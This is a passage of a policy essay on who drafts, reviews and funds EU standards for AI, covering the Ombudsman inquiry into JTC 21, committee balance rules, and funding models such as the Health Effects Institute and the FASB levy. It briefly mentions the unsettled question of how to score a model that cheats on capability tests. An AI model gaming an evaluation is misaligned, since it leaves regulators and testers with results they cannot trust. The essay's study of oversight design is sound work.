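*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose because the Commission refused to give two nonprofits copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, on the grounds that CEN held the copyright. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, since people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The German standards body DIN (2026) lists the German version of EN 18286 from €149.80, but anyone should now be able to request a cited standard from the Commission.

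The Commission reads this judgment narrowly. It holds that drafts, experts' contributions and minutes are not part of EU law, and that it must refuse access to them to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This follows fairly well from the Court's reasoning, because nobody gains a presumption of conformity by following a draft. But it means that outsiders who read the law cannot find out why a clause is missing. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, argues that the drafting itself must be open too. Neither judgment settled that point, though the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows continuing pressure for more openness.

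### Systemic risk and unsettled methods

If standards on systemic risk were requested in January 2027 and took as long as EN 18286, the first would be cited around June 2030. Developers would have released several generations of models by then, and a test the committee chose in 2027 might no longer distinguish between them. Lessons from JTC 21 could speed up drafting, but systemic risk is a harder subject.

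Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a limit on lead because laboratories know how to measure it and have long experience of its effects. They doubt that the experts on high-risk AI will agree on similar numbers. For systemic risk, nobody has settled how hard testers should try to elicit a model's abilities or how they should score a model that cheats. A clause on either question would provoke the kind of sustained opposition that makes a working group delete it. The group couldn't settle the argument by making the clause a recommendation either, because, as the JRC notes, a document that contains only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity.

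The Commission's checklist would also cause difficulties. It calls for reproducible tests, but few tests for dangerous capabilities are reproducible yet. It also calls for requirements on the product rather than on the company and its resources, but many systemic-risk duties concern what the developer does, such as reporting incidents. The second difficulty is probably manageable, since the Commission has cited EN 18286, a standard entirely about how a company organises its work.

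The slow procedure has advantages once a method is stable. Experts from more than 20 countries would examine it, and a text that national bodies had voted on would have broader support than one that 13 people wrote. A presumption of conformity makes sense for a test that has passed this review, but not for one that is still immature.

A committee could therefore start with matters people already largely agree on, such as what a test report must contain, how to record the model version and settings, and how to compare results between laboratories. The tests and limits could stay in the Code for now, because the AI Office can have it revised without a vote by national bodies.

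Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. This division depends on whether a standard on reporting would end that option for reporting alone or for the whole Code, which the Act leaves unclear. The Commission would need to settle this before sending the request. Otherwise, the first narrow standard could leave developers with no recognised way to show that their tests are adequate.

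## Who may draft, comment and vote

A request for standards on systemic risk would also raise the question of who writes them. Outsiders can influence a standard by commenting on a draft, writing it or voting on whether to adopt it, and these roles carry very different amounts of power. Commenters depend on the drafters to accept their suggestions. Drafters choose the wording that everyone else reacts to, and most of that wording will go unquestioned in a long technical text. Voters can reject the text but can seldom rewrite it.

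In JTC 21, experts draft the standards, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. Since 2023, EU law has allowed only those national bodies to decide whether to adopt a requested standard. A consumer group or trade union can therefore have experts in every working group but no vote on adoption.

Counting a committee's experts shows only who could have drafted the text. Suppose a committee has ten experts whose companies pay them to spend eight hours a week on the work, and 20 from elsewhere who spend two. The company experts are then a third of the members but work two-thirds of the hours. Someone who runs meetings and helps judge whether the group has reached consensus may also have more influence than several ordinary members. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, has such a role as leader of the JTC 21 working group on risk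 management and quality management.

### The complaint about JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) claimed that the European bodies writing AI standards are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. The group's announcement, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), argues that this skew matters more for AI than for earlier products because previous standards dealt with technical matters such as machine safety or chemicals in toys, whereas those for the AI Act also put rules on fundamental rights and fairness into practice. This slightly overstates the difference, since a limit on a chemical in toys also involves a judgement about acceptable harm. But experts have no way to measure fairness that is comparable to measuring a chemical.

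Before publishing, the group asked the Commission about its role. The Commission replied on 8 January 2025 that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produced or how they produced it. In May, the group asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, along with the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission answered in August that it held no such documents.

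That answer points to a gap in the EU's rules on access to documents, which cover only what an institution holds. Five AI Office officials can log in to the standards bodies' platform and open JTC 21's folders, but the Commission says that the documents belong to CEN and CENELEC and that the platform names only the national body that appointed each expert. The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider its refusal but did not.

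It had already complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, on 16 July 2025, according to the European Ombudsman's record of the case. It asked the Commission to:

- publish the experts' affiliations;
- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- open the minutes and working documents of the committee and its working groups;
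- improve the balance of interests in standard-setting.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She found the Commission's denial of responsibility hard to reconcile with recent court judgments. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect its interim reviews of the drafts, the confidentiality rules, and a list of members with their affiliations.

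The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the process but maintained that the standards bodies are private organisations whose internal rules are their own affair. It also noted that the complaint did not mention the group's meeting with Commission officials or the request for documents.

In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors JTC 21 and tries to include more people. She considered the transparency questions unresolved and asked for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted to know what legal means the Commission has to make the standards bodies more open, and how it would handle requests for documents about their work.

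On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, but the Ombudsman can't force it to comply. The Commission's request for AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society to take part. To comply, the Commission could try to have these reports include the experts' affiliations, although the standards bodies might argue that the law doesn't let it demand them.

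### Two counts of one committee

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 55% of JTC 21's 143 members, or about 79 people (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*), represent companies or consultancies (Fabbri, *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns*). Fabbri's article adds that the organisations representing societal interests have fewer resources than the companies.

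The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. It was citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025, which asked experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. The Commission gave no separate figure for any of these groups and did not say how many experts had answered. The results are on the standards bodies' internal platform, where the public can't check them.

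Both counts could be correct. The largest uncertainty is probably what "independents" means, because a self-employed consultant might describe herself as independent while Corporate Europe Observatory counts her as a consultant. If eight of the 79 people it counted as business described themselves that way, the business share would fall from 55% to just under 50%. The two counts may also cover somewhat different people, since the questionnaire came later and concerned the working groups.

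The people who answer a questionnaire may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a committee has 110 experts from business and 90 from elsewhere, and 40% of the business experts and 60% of the others reply. The replies would come from 44 business experts and 54 others, so the others would appear to have a 55% majority even though they are a minority of the committee.

Even a perfect count would leave out who attends, who writes the text and who pays for their time. It would also omit the national committees that instruct the voting bodies. A multinational company can join these committees in several countries. In a more useful study, researchers would trace who proposed each wording in ten disputed clauses, who objected and what survived. They would need the minutes and the experts' affiliations, which are the documents requested in the complaint.

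CEN and CENELEC's rules currently restrict working documents to the organisations that cooperate with them. Their code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing, without prior consent, who contributed information that isn't in the official minutes or whom that person works for. The Commission earlier cited data protection and copyright as reasons not to publish the minutes and the list of participants. Neither seems a strong reason to hide participants' affiliations. The Commission publishes declarations of interest for its own scientific panel, and disclosing who drafted a standard would not reduce its sales.

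The Commission's argument that drafts and minutes have no legal effect is also weaker now that EN 18286 has been cited. The minutes still aren't law, but they explain the origin of clauses that now give companies a presumption of conformity.

### Would conflict-of-interest rules exclude the experts?

The Ombudsman asked whether the standards bodies could adopt rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on policy. The Commission objected mainly that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that supply AI systems and deprive the committee of "much needed technical industry expertise". It added that companies are also the main users of the standards, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part.

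The complaint's four requests concern disclosure and balance. The objection would be a good one against a ban on company experts, but the complaint did not demand a ban. A developer's engineer could keep drafting after stating her employer, as could a consultant after naming his clients. The Commission said little about disclosure except that somebody would have to assess its impact on the standards bodies' business model.

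The expert-group rules are also less strict than this reply suggests. Under the Commission's 2016 decision on expert groups, the conflict-of-interest requirement applies to people appointed in a personal capacity, who must act independently. Companies, trade unions and campaign groups can join as organisations that openly represent an interest. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which began work in 2018, included employees of Google and IBM. JTC 21 could make the same distinction and publish which experts speak for an employer.

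Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. If a developer's engineer writes a clause that suits her company, readers will know who employs her but may not have the expertise to notice the problem. Some institutions therefore also limit what people with a conflict may do.

### The cancer agency's division of work

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, evaluates whether things such as pesticides, tobacco smoke or processed meat can cause cancer. For each evaluation, it brings together a working group of scientists and checks their declarations of interest. It also admits other people, who have more limited rights.

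| Role | May draft | May decide the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Working group member, with no conflict of interest | Yes | Yes |
| Invited specialist, with essential knowledge and a conflict of interest | Only parts that do not describe or interpret the cancer data | No |
| Representative of a health agency | No | No |
| Observer, for example from a company | No | No |

The working group tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Invited specialists can answer questions and explain how people use a product or how much of it they encounter. Observers may speak when the chair allows it.

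In 2015, a working group of 17 scientists classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Christopher Portier, an American scientist who worked part-time for an environmental advocacy group, took part as an invited specialist and so had no vote. Monsanto, which made glyphosate, had an observer at the meeting. The rule therefore restricted the advocacy group's employee as well as the company, but it could not cover interests that arose later. Portier later became a paid consultant for law firms suing Monsanto, and critics used this to attack the classification.

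IARC's practice shows that conflict-of-interest rules need not deprive a process of expertise. A standards committee could divide the work on the uplift clause in the same way. Developers' staff would explain how to run the model and what a trial would cost, and could draft the description of the test equipment. Experts without a stake would decide whether the test is valid, write the limit and vote on it.

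The most serious limit of this comparison is access to data. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, so its working group doesn't depend on companies to disclose unpublished studies. In the same year as IARC's classification, the European Food Safety Authority, which also considered unpublished company studies, found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. Drafters of AI standards would depend far more on unpublished material. If developers lost their votes and responded by withholding their test results, the independent experts would have little to evaluate, so a rule removing developers' votes would also need to require disclosure.

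Description and interpretation are also easier to separate in cancer research than in AI testing. IARC can ask a specialist how farmers spray a pesticide without asking whether the pesticide is dangerous. But when a developer's engineer explains how much elicitation is enough, she is partly deciding what the test can show. The working group would need a second opinion on such points, ideally from a public institute that has tested the same model.

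IARC also judges whether something can cause cancer and leaves the rules to regulators. Independent drafters of a standard, however, could easily write a clause that no laboratory can carry out. They could reduce this risk by asking developers for a written feasibility review before the vote and publishing a reply to each objection. Developers would then have a strong right to be heard but no vote on the limit.

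The remaining difficulty is finding enough people. The Commission filled its scientific panel under a similar rule, so independent specialists exist, but it may be much harder to find ones who can spend years drafting. Many of the best candidates will also have worked for a developer recently. Even with a ban on current employees, the committee would still have to decide how long former employees must wait before joining.

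### A cap of one third

The United States has a less drastic method, which lets companies vote but limits their number. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards and checks their procedures. Under its usual test of balance, no single interest category may hold more than one third of the seats on a committee that votes on a safety standard, or a majority on a committee that votes on any other standard. The committee has to consider at least three categories: producers, users and people with a general interest. Adopting a standard normally takes two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

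If every member votes, the cap on seats stops any single category from blocking a standard. On a committee with 24 seats, a standard needs 16 votes and a category can hold at most eight seats. If all eight oppose the text, the other 16 members can still adopt it. With nine seats, the category could block it, because only 15 members would be left to vote in favour.

When developers hold exactly one third of the seats, this protection fails if one other member is absent. With 15 of the 16 supporters present, 23 people vote and only 65% are in favour. The table assumes that developers always attend and all oppose the text, while everyone else supports it.

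| Developers' seats out of 24 | Votes in favour with everyone present | Result | Supporters who must be absent for the text to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | Adopted | 7 |
| 7 | 17 | Adopted | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | Adopted | 1 |
| 9 | 15 | Blocked | 0 |

If each of the 16 supporters independently has a 95% chance of attending, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be missing. Eight developers who always attend could therefore block more than half of such votes. People from small organisations, who have nobody to stand in for them, are probably the most likely to be absent. A committee on systemic risk could deal with this by letting members send a substitute or vote in writing, or by capping developers at six or seven seats.

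The cap also depends on honest classification. If a consultant in the general-interest category works mainly for a developer, that developer's side has nine votes in practice. Nobody could properly apply a cap to JTC 21 without the information about consultants' clients requested in the complaint.

Members in different voting categories can have the same interests. A committee might give eight seats to developers, eight to companies that build products on their models and eight to everyone else, including public-interest members. The first two groups may both want a lenient test, one to release its models sooner and the other to get them sooner. Together they would have 16 votes and could adopt the standard even if the other eight members all objected. The danger from a misused model falls largely on people who are neither producers nor users, so they may need their own category and a rule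 that a standard cannot pass unless some of them agree.

Applying the one-third test directly to JTC 21 would be misleading, because the people counted in Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% do not all belong to one category and do not cast the formal votes. It would make more sense to ask national bodies to balance the committees that decide each country's vote. The EU could also require that no single category lead more than a third of the working groups, since group leaders have influence long before the vote.

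### Getting absent groups into the work

EU law recognises four organisations that represent interests that are otherwise weak in standard-setting, and all of them follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads a working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation runs the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in all the groups, while ECOS, which represents environmental interests, mostly observes. Groups for children's rights and equality also take part. The Commission acknowledges that the four organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the processes, a lack of awareness and skills in standardisation, and scattered participation at national level.

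Part of the difficulty is workload. If each of JTC 21's five working groups required two hours of meetings a week and two hours of preparation, following them all would take 20 hours a week. An organisation's only policy officer would have to spend half her time on it for years. Public grants can pay for some of those hours, but the committee can also reduce them by announcing in advance when it will discuss a contested clause and circulating a short, plain-language note on what the choice would mean. A small organisation could then skip the discussions of file formats and attend the one on a safety limit.

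European countries without a large AI developer can vote through their national bodies, but those bodies may have nobody who has ever tested an advanced model. A briefing from a public institute before the vote would mean they didn't have to rely only on the drafters' account. Kenya belongs to the international measurement network but has no national body in CEN, even though a pandemic started with a model's help would spread beyond Europe. For international standards, ISO lets national bodies from developing countries share committee roles with more experienced ones, which it calls "twinning". A European committee could at least invite comments from the network's members and answer them.

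The public as a whole is harder to represent. Consumer organisations know how products harm their buyers, but most of the people at risk from a misused model never bought it. People don't need to understand elicitation to have a view on how much risk is acceptable. NICE, the body that advises on treatments for England's health service, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002 to consider the value judgements behind its guidance. A similar panel could hear what experts expect at 5 and 15 points of uplift and recommend a limit. A panel of 30 can't represent a continent. Whoever writes its briefing would also have a lot of influence, so both sides of the dispute should be able to comment on the briefing beforehand.

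### What openness costs

Wider participation takes time, and late standards also do harm. To meet the one-third cap, a committee with 12 developers among its 24 members would have to recruit 12 people from other categories or remove six developers. Recruiting would delay the work and bring in people who are new to drafting, and inexperienced drafters were one reason for JTC 21's delays. Removing developers would be quicker but would lose expertise. A committee could avoid most of this delay by filling the other seats before drafting starts.

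Publishing members' names and affiliations has almost no drawbacks, apart from some risk of harassment for experts on controversial subjects. Publishing minutes is more difficult, because an engineer is less likely to admit that her company's test doesn't work if a journalist can quote her. The committee could publish a complete list of members, along with its arguments and decisions, without saying who made each remark. Outsiders would then learn why a clause was removed, but not which company first objected to it, which they would need to know to trace lobbying. The committee could therefore still attribute formal written proposals, since companies have time to consider these before sending them.

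Details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard should not be public. As with test results, someone outside the companies should check which details qualify. This exception covers little of the information requested in the complaint, because knowing that a developer is one of a consultant's clients would not help an attacker.

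## Who pays, and how to keep funders from steering

If a committee limits developers' votes, developers may contribute less money and fewer staff and computers. Someone else then has to pay for the work, and every source of money brings its own pressure on the results.

### What the work costs

Suppose a research body has €20 million a year to develop and check tests for general-purpose models.

| Item | What it covers | Who often pays now | Yearly cost (€ million) |
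|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' time | 40 experts, one day a week | Their employers | 1.5 |
| Secretariat | 15 staff | Standards bodies, governments | 1.5 |
| Travel | Meetings and laboratory visits | Experts' employers | 0.5 |
| Compute | Running and scoring tests | Developers, public institutes | 4 |
| Model access | Secure rooms, engineers to set up unrestricted versions | Developers | 2 |
| Experiments | Two large uplift studies | Governments, foundations, industry bodies | 10.5 |

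Experiments take more than half of the money because people are expensive to study. If each participant spent as long in the laboratory as participants did in the 2025 biology trial, a trial with 540 people per group would need about 155,000 hours. At €20 an hour, the participants' pay alone would cost €3.1 million.

The experts cost much less. Paying 40 of them €100 an hour for one day a week comes to about €1.5 million a year, or 7.5% of the budget. A body that can pay for the experiments can therefore also pay independent experts, and it saves little by borrowing experts from their employers.

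### Members, buyers, governments and donors

Industry consortia usually charge their members. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation (2025) set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after free software and protocols that connect AI models to other programs. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, puts the price of top-tier membership at $350,000 but does not specify whether members pay this once or every year. Eight companies joined at that level, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so they would pay a total of $2.8 million at full price.

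A consortium's members have little reason to oppose a protocol that makes their products work together, but a safety limit can reduce a member's sales. A consortium that wrote such a limit, as the Appia Foundation might, would risk losing members' fees whenever it made the limit stricter.

Standards bodies also sell their documents. Experts who draft European standards assign the right to exploit their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the resulting standards. No single buyer can threaten such a body, but it keeps drafts from the public partly because it needs to sell its documents. Sales would also raise little for a standard on systemic risk, because only a few companies develop models that pose such risk. The German standards body charges €149.80 for EN 18286, and at that price it would take about 6,700 copies to raise a million euros. Free access to cited standards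 could reduce sales further.

Public grants help weaker groups take part. The European Commission gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. This €4.2 million covers all their standards work, from toys to AI. If one employee costs €100,000 a year, the trade unions' grant pays for fewer than four people to follow every European standard that affects workers. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding grew between 2015 and 2023 and covers most of the four organisations' costs. The groups therefore depend on an institution whose decisions they may need to criticise.

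Government budgets for testing AI vary a lot. Britain's institute started in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had about £66 million a year. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. In 2025, the EU's AI Office offered contracts worth €9.08 million for outside help with evaluations. The contracts covered chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing agents. The British institute's yearly budget is roughly eight times the total value of these contracts, though the AI Office also has its own staff.

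A publicly funded institute may have to please a minister, even though it doesn't have to please developers. A government that hopes to attract a developer could prefer favorable findings about that developer's models, and a new government can cut the institute's budget.

Foundations can support work that neither companies nor governments want to pay for. Their donors choose the hazards that worry them most, which are not necessarily the most urgent. Donors may also have ties to the industry. Open Philanthropy, long one of the largest funders of research on AI risk, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2023, started with just over $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists.

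### The Health Effects Institute

Companies and their regulator can also pay jointly. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston studies air pollution and usually gets about half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from vehicle makers. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), by HEI's former president, describes how it began. A 1977 law made vehicle companies test how their emissions affect health. The companies and the EPA already distrusted each other, and each produced studies to defend its own position. In 1980, they founded HEI to do research that both could believe.

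HEI separates the people who pay from the people who choose and judge the research:

1. The sponsors and other interested groups suggest priorities for a five-year research plan.
2. A board, whose members both the EPA's head and the main industry sponsors have to accept, appoints two scientific committees. The sponsors have no say in these appointments.
3. The research committee invites proposals and, after outside scientists have rated them, selects the studies. The board checks the process and approves the funding.
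4. The review committee, which had no part in selecting the studies, examines the final reports.
5. HEI publishes every result, whether or not a sponsor likes it, along with the review committee's comments. It takes no position on policy, because readers might then suspect that later results merely supported the position.

This separation costs money. The Health Effects Institute spent $4.8 million on studies in the year to June 2025 and another $1.2 million on planning, selecting and reviewing them, according to its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). That is 25 cents for every dollar spent on studies. At the same rate, the invented AI body would have to spend €2.1 million of its €10.5 million experiment budget on planning, selecting and reviewing.

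Separation can also make research less useful to the people who need it. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that EPA and industry officials both considered HEI's work credible and objective. The EPA got two dollars of research for each federal dollar. But the agency rated "at least 44 percent" of the research as highly relevant to current policy, and the auditors suggested that the agency and HEI talk more openly.

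HEI's rules give sponsors much more influence over the choice of research questions than over the results. An AI developer in the same position could keep a topic out of the five-year plan without interfering in any study, and developers already have strong influence over which questions get studied. A public body could instead write the plan, after asking developers for proposals and publishing them. Readers could then see which topics the developers had opposed.

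### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known test began with a study it had not commissioned. In 1993, Douglas Dockery of Harvard and his colleagues reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After they adjusted for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study of 552,138 adults, based on American Cancer Society data, found a 17% difference between the most and least polluted cities.

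In 1997, the EPA relied partly on these studies when it set a new limit on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and agreed to open their data to a team that HEI would choose.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute limited the involvement of interested parties. Its board appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa through a competition. An advisory board that included interested groups could suggest questions at the start. A separate panel reviewed the finished work, and the original researchers added their comments to the published report.

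Krewski's team first checked a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. For the six cities, it found a relative risk of 1.28, meaning a 28% higher death rate, compared with 1.26 in the original study. For the larger study, it found 1.18, compared with 1.17 originally.

The team then changed the assumptions. Most changes made little difference, but a few weakened the link between fine particles and deaths. The link shrank when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the six cities, it also dropped substantially when the team included the general fall in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. HEI published all of this, and its reviewers warned that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

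Vehicle makers paid about half of HEI's usual budget, yet the reanalysis supported evidence for a rule that many companies opposed. This suggests that the separation worked here, though one case can't show that sponsors never influence HEI. The reanalysis came out three years after the EPA set its limit, and some researchers still dispute the link. But the reanalysis did answer the suspicion that the original researchers had made up or miscalculated their results.

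An AI institute could use the same arrangement for an uplift study whose details are too dangerous to publish. The developer or laboratory that holds the data would give an outside team confidential access to it, but would not choose the team or approve its conclusions.

### When the government half shrinks

The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists 24 vehicle and engine companies, so none of them is indispensable. The EPA is a single funder, and its funding has become less reliable. It gave HEI $25 million for 2010 to 2015, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2013), and another $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). A third grant of $25 million ran from April 2020 to March 2025. The next grant, listed in HigherGov's database of federal awards, runs from September 2025 to August 2030.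 It is worth $15 million, 40% less than the previous one, and started five months after that one ended.

In HEI's accounts to June 2025, EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's total payments to HEI still rose, because its contracts for energy research more than doubled to $5.1 million. But money for energy research can't necessarily replace a grant for studies of traffic pollution. There is no sign that the EPA cut the grant because of a finding, but the cut makes HEI's original programme more dependent on vehicle makers, which equal funding was supposed to prevent.

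### The accounting levy

American accounting has gone further and made companies pay for the body that sets its standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body founded in 1973, writes the rules for US companies' accounts. Its money used to come from publication sales and donations. In 2001, the five largest audit firms gave $3.54 million of the $6.6 million it received in donations (Cheney, 2003, *No more donations*). These firms had to apply FASB's standards, and a firm that was unhappy could threaten to stop donating. Investors, who rely on company accounts, gave "just a pittance", according to the SEC Historical Society.

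Donations fell to $5.3 million in 2002. One of the five firms, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed in a scandal, and the accountants' professional institute skipped its usual contribution of about $700,000. Cheney doesn't report that anyone was punishing FASB for a standard, but FASB's parent foundation still had to withdraw $3.75 million from its reserves that year.

Congress changed the system with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises financial markets, describes the compulsory fee in its *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025). Companies that issue securities to the public must pay a share of the fee every year. It can't exceed the expenses that FASB is allowed to recover, and the SEC reviews it each year. FASB can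 still sell publications as long as the SEC judges that this doesn't endanger FASB's independence. Neither FASB nor its parent foundation accepts contributions from the accounting profession any more.

Each company's share depends on its market value. In 2024, 8,706 companies paid $42.9 million, an average of about $4,900 each, according to CFO Dive (2026). The 2026 fee is about $29 million, which is 11% below the previous year's $32.8 million and a little over half of FASB's $55.3 million budget. Publications and investments bring in most of the rest.

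A company that dislikes a standard can no longer withhold its money, but politicians who control approval of the fee can still use it as leverage. In July 2025, a House committee released a spending proposal that would have barred the SEC from approving FASB's budget unless FASB withdrew a rule on tax disclosure (Bloomberg Government, *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules*, 2025). The rule makes companies state how much income tax they pay to particular governments. Business groups disliked it and investors supported it (Thomson Reuters, *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts*).

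The spending law that President Trump signed in November 2025 left out the threat, and CFO Dive reported that FASB had kept its rule. One accounting professor called the episode "unprecedented". The threat failed only because legislators dropped it during their own negotiations, and nothing in the levy would have protected FASB.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US audit firms, depends on a similar levy. The SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million (Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*), and some observers expected weaker enforcement as a result. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended close control of the budget, arguing that the fee works like a tax on public companies (King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). Companies that can't refuse to pay do need somebody to check the spending, but that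 person could limit the total and audit the accounts without being able to make the money depend on a particular standard.

A levy may also reduce companies' voluntary giving to other groups. The 2002 levy did not fund FASB's sister board, which writes accounting rules for state and local governments. *Financial Accounting Foundation*, an article from that time, predicted that companies would be less willing to support that board voluntarily once they received a yearly bill for FASB. A levy for AI testing could similarly draw company money away from independent research groups.

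### A levy on developers

The invented AI body could spread its €20 million among developers in proportion to their revenue from general-purpose models in the EU:

payment = budget × developer's revenue / all developers' revenue

With total revenue of €20 billion, each developer pays 0.1% of its own.

| Developer | Revenue (€ million) | Share of revenue | Payment (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 50% | 10 |
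| B | 6,000 | 30% | 6 |
| C | 3,000 | 15% | 3 |
| D | 800 | 4% | 0.8 |
| E | 200 | 1% | 0.2 |

Suppose the body then publishes a trial in which A's newest model raises novices' success by 12 points, above a limit of 5, and A calls the trial flawed. The outcome depends on whether A is required to pay the body.

| | Voluntary payment | Compulsory payment |
|---|---|---|
| A's payment after the finding | Nothing, if it leaves | €10 million |
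| The body's income | €10 million | €20 million |
| Money left for experiments | €0.5 million | €10.5 million |
| A's remaining options | Offer to return on conditions | Ask for a reanalysis, go to court or lobby whoever approves the budget |

If A leaves, the body still has to pay €9.5 million for its experts, staff, travel, compute and model access. That leaves only €0.5 million for experiments, so it can no longer repeat the trial to check whether A was right. The other four developers would have to double their payments to fill the gap, and D and E might reasonably refuse to pay for a dispute about another developer's model.

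A may not need to make a threat. The body's director knows that half of its income comes from A and may delay an awkward report until A has renewed its contribution. Outsiders would not see the report or any sign of pressure. If payment is compulsory, the director has no financial reason to delay, and A's best response is to produce better evidence.

Capping each contribution is a common way to limit a large donor's influence, but it works badly with so few payers. If nobody could pay more than a quarter of the budget, A, B and C would pay €5 million each. D and E would have to cover the remaining €5 million, with D paying €4 million and E €1 million. Each would pay 0.5% of its revenue, ten times A's rate. Public money could cover the shortfall instead, or legislators could drop the cap, since a cap matters less when nobody can withhold payment.

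The basis of the levy matters too. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A developer that makes a loss would pay nothing under such a cap, however capable its models are. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem, but a company could argue about how much of its revenue comes from a model it builds into a search engine, or release an open model that earns almost nothing. A minimum payment for every model with systemic risk would cover both cases.

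### Longer budgets and reserves

The AI Act contains no levy of this kind, so EU legislators would have to create one. Until they did, developers could sign five-year contracts with no right to withdraw. In the example, A would still owe €10 million a year after the unwelcome trial. A would regain its influence as the contract neared its end, so the body should negotiate renewal at least a year early and have different developers renew in different years.

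Government money needs similar protection. The SEC reviews FASB's fee every year, and each review gives politicians a chance to attach conditions. Fixing the rate of a levy in law for five years would give them fewer chances. The body would also need the freedom to move money between projects, because a five-year plan for testing models could be out of date after one year.

Reserves let an organization keep operating while it replaces a funder that leaves. FASB's parent foundation aimed to hold enough for a year's operations but was still short of that in 2003. HEI's net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in the two years to June 2025. Donors had restricted the use of most of what remained, which left about $2.1 million for general purposes, or roughly seven weeks of spending. If the invented body added 10% to its levy, it would take ten years to save a year's budget, so a public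 grant at the start would be more practical.

### Payment in compute and access

Developers may prefer to contribute computing time, free use of their models or the help of their engineers. These can help testers who are short of compute or don't know the model well. METR, for instance, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has used free model access and computing credits from them.

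These contributions have drawbacks as a replacement for money. If A pays its €10 million in credits for its own models, the body can't use them to pay laboratory participants or reviewers, or perhaps even to test B's model. The credits may also cost A much less than their list price. If providing them costs A €3 million, A gets a 70% discount while B pays in full. When the tests run on A's computers, A may also be able to see the questions.

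A levy could therefore accept credits, valued at what they cost the developer to provide, for up to a small share of the payment, such as 10%. The developer would hand them over at the start of the year and could not take them back. Access to the model for required tests should not count as payment. If it did, a developer already legally required to let the AI Office evaluate its model would get a discount for obeying the law, and a developer in a dispute with the testers could withdraw its funding and model access together.

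## Standing bodies, legal backing and revision

A levy is useful only if a permanent body exists to spend it. The 13 people who wrote the Code finished in July 2025, and the AI Office is now responsible for keeping it current. Researchers have proposed permanent bodies that would revise standards as models change.

### A taskforce, a board and a network of institutes

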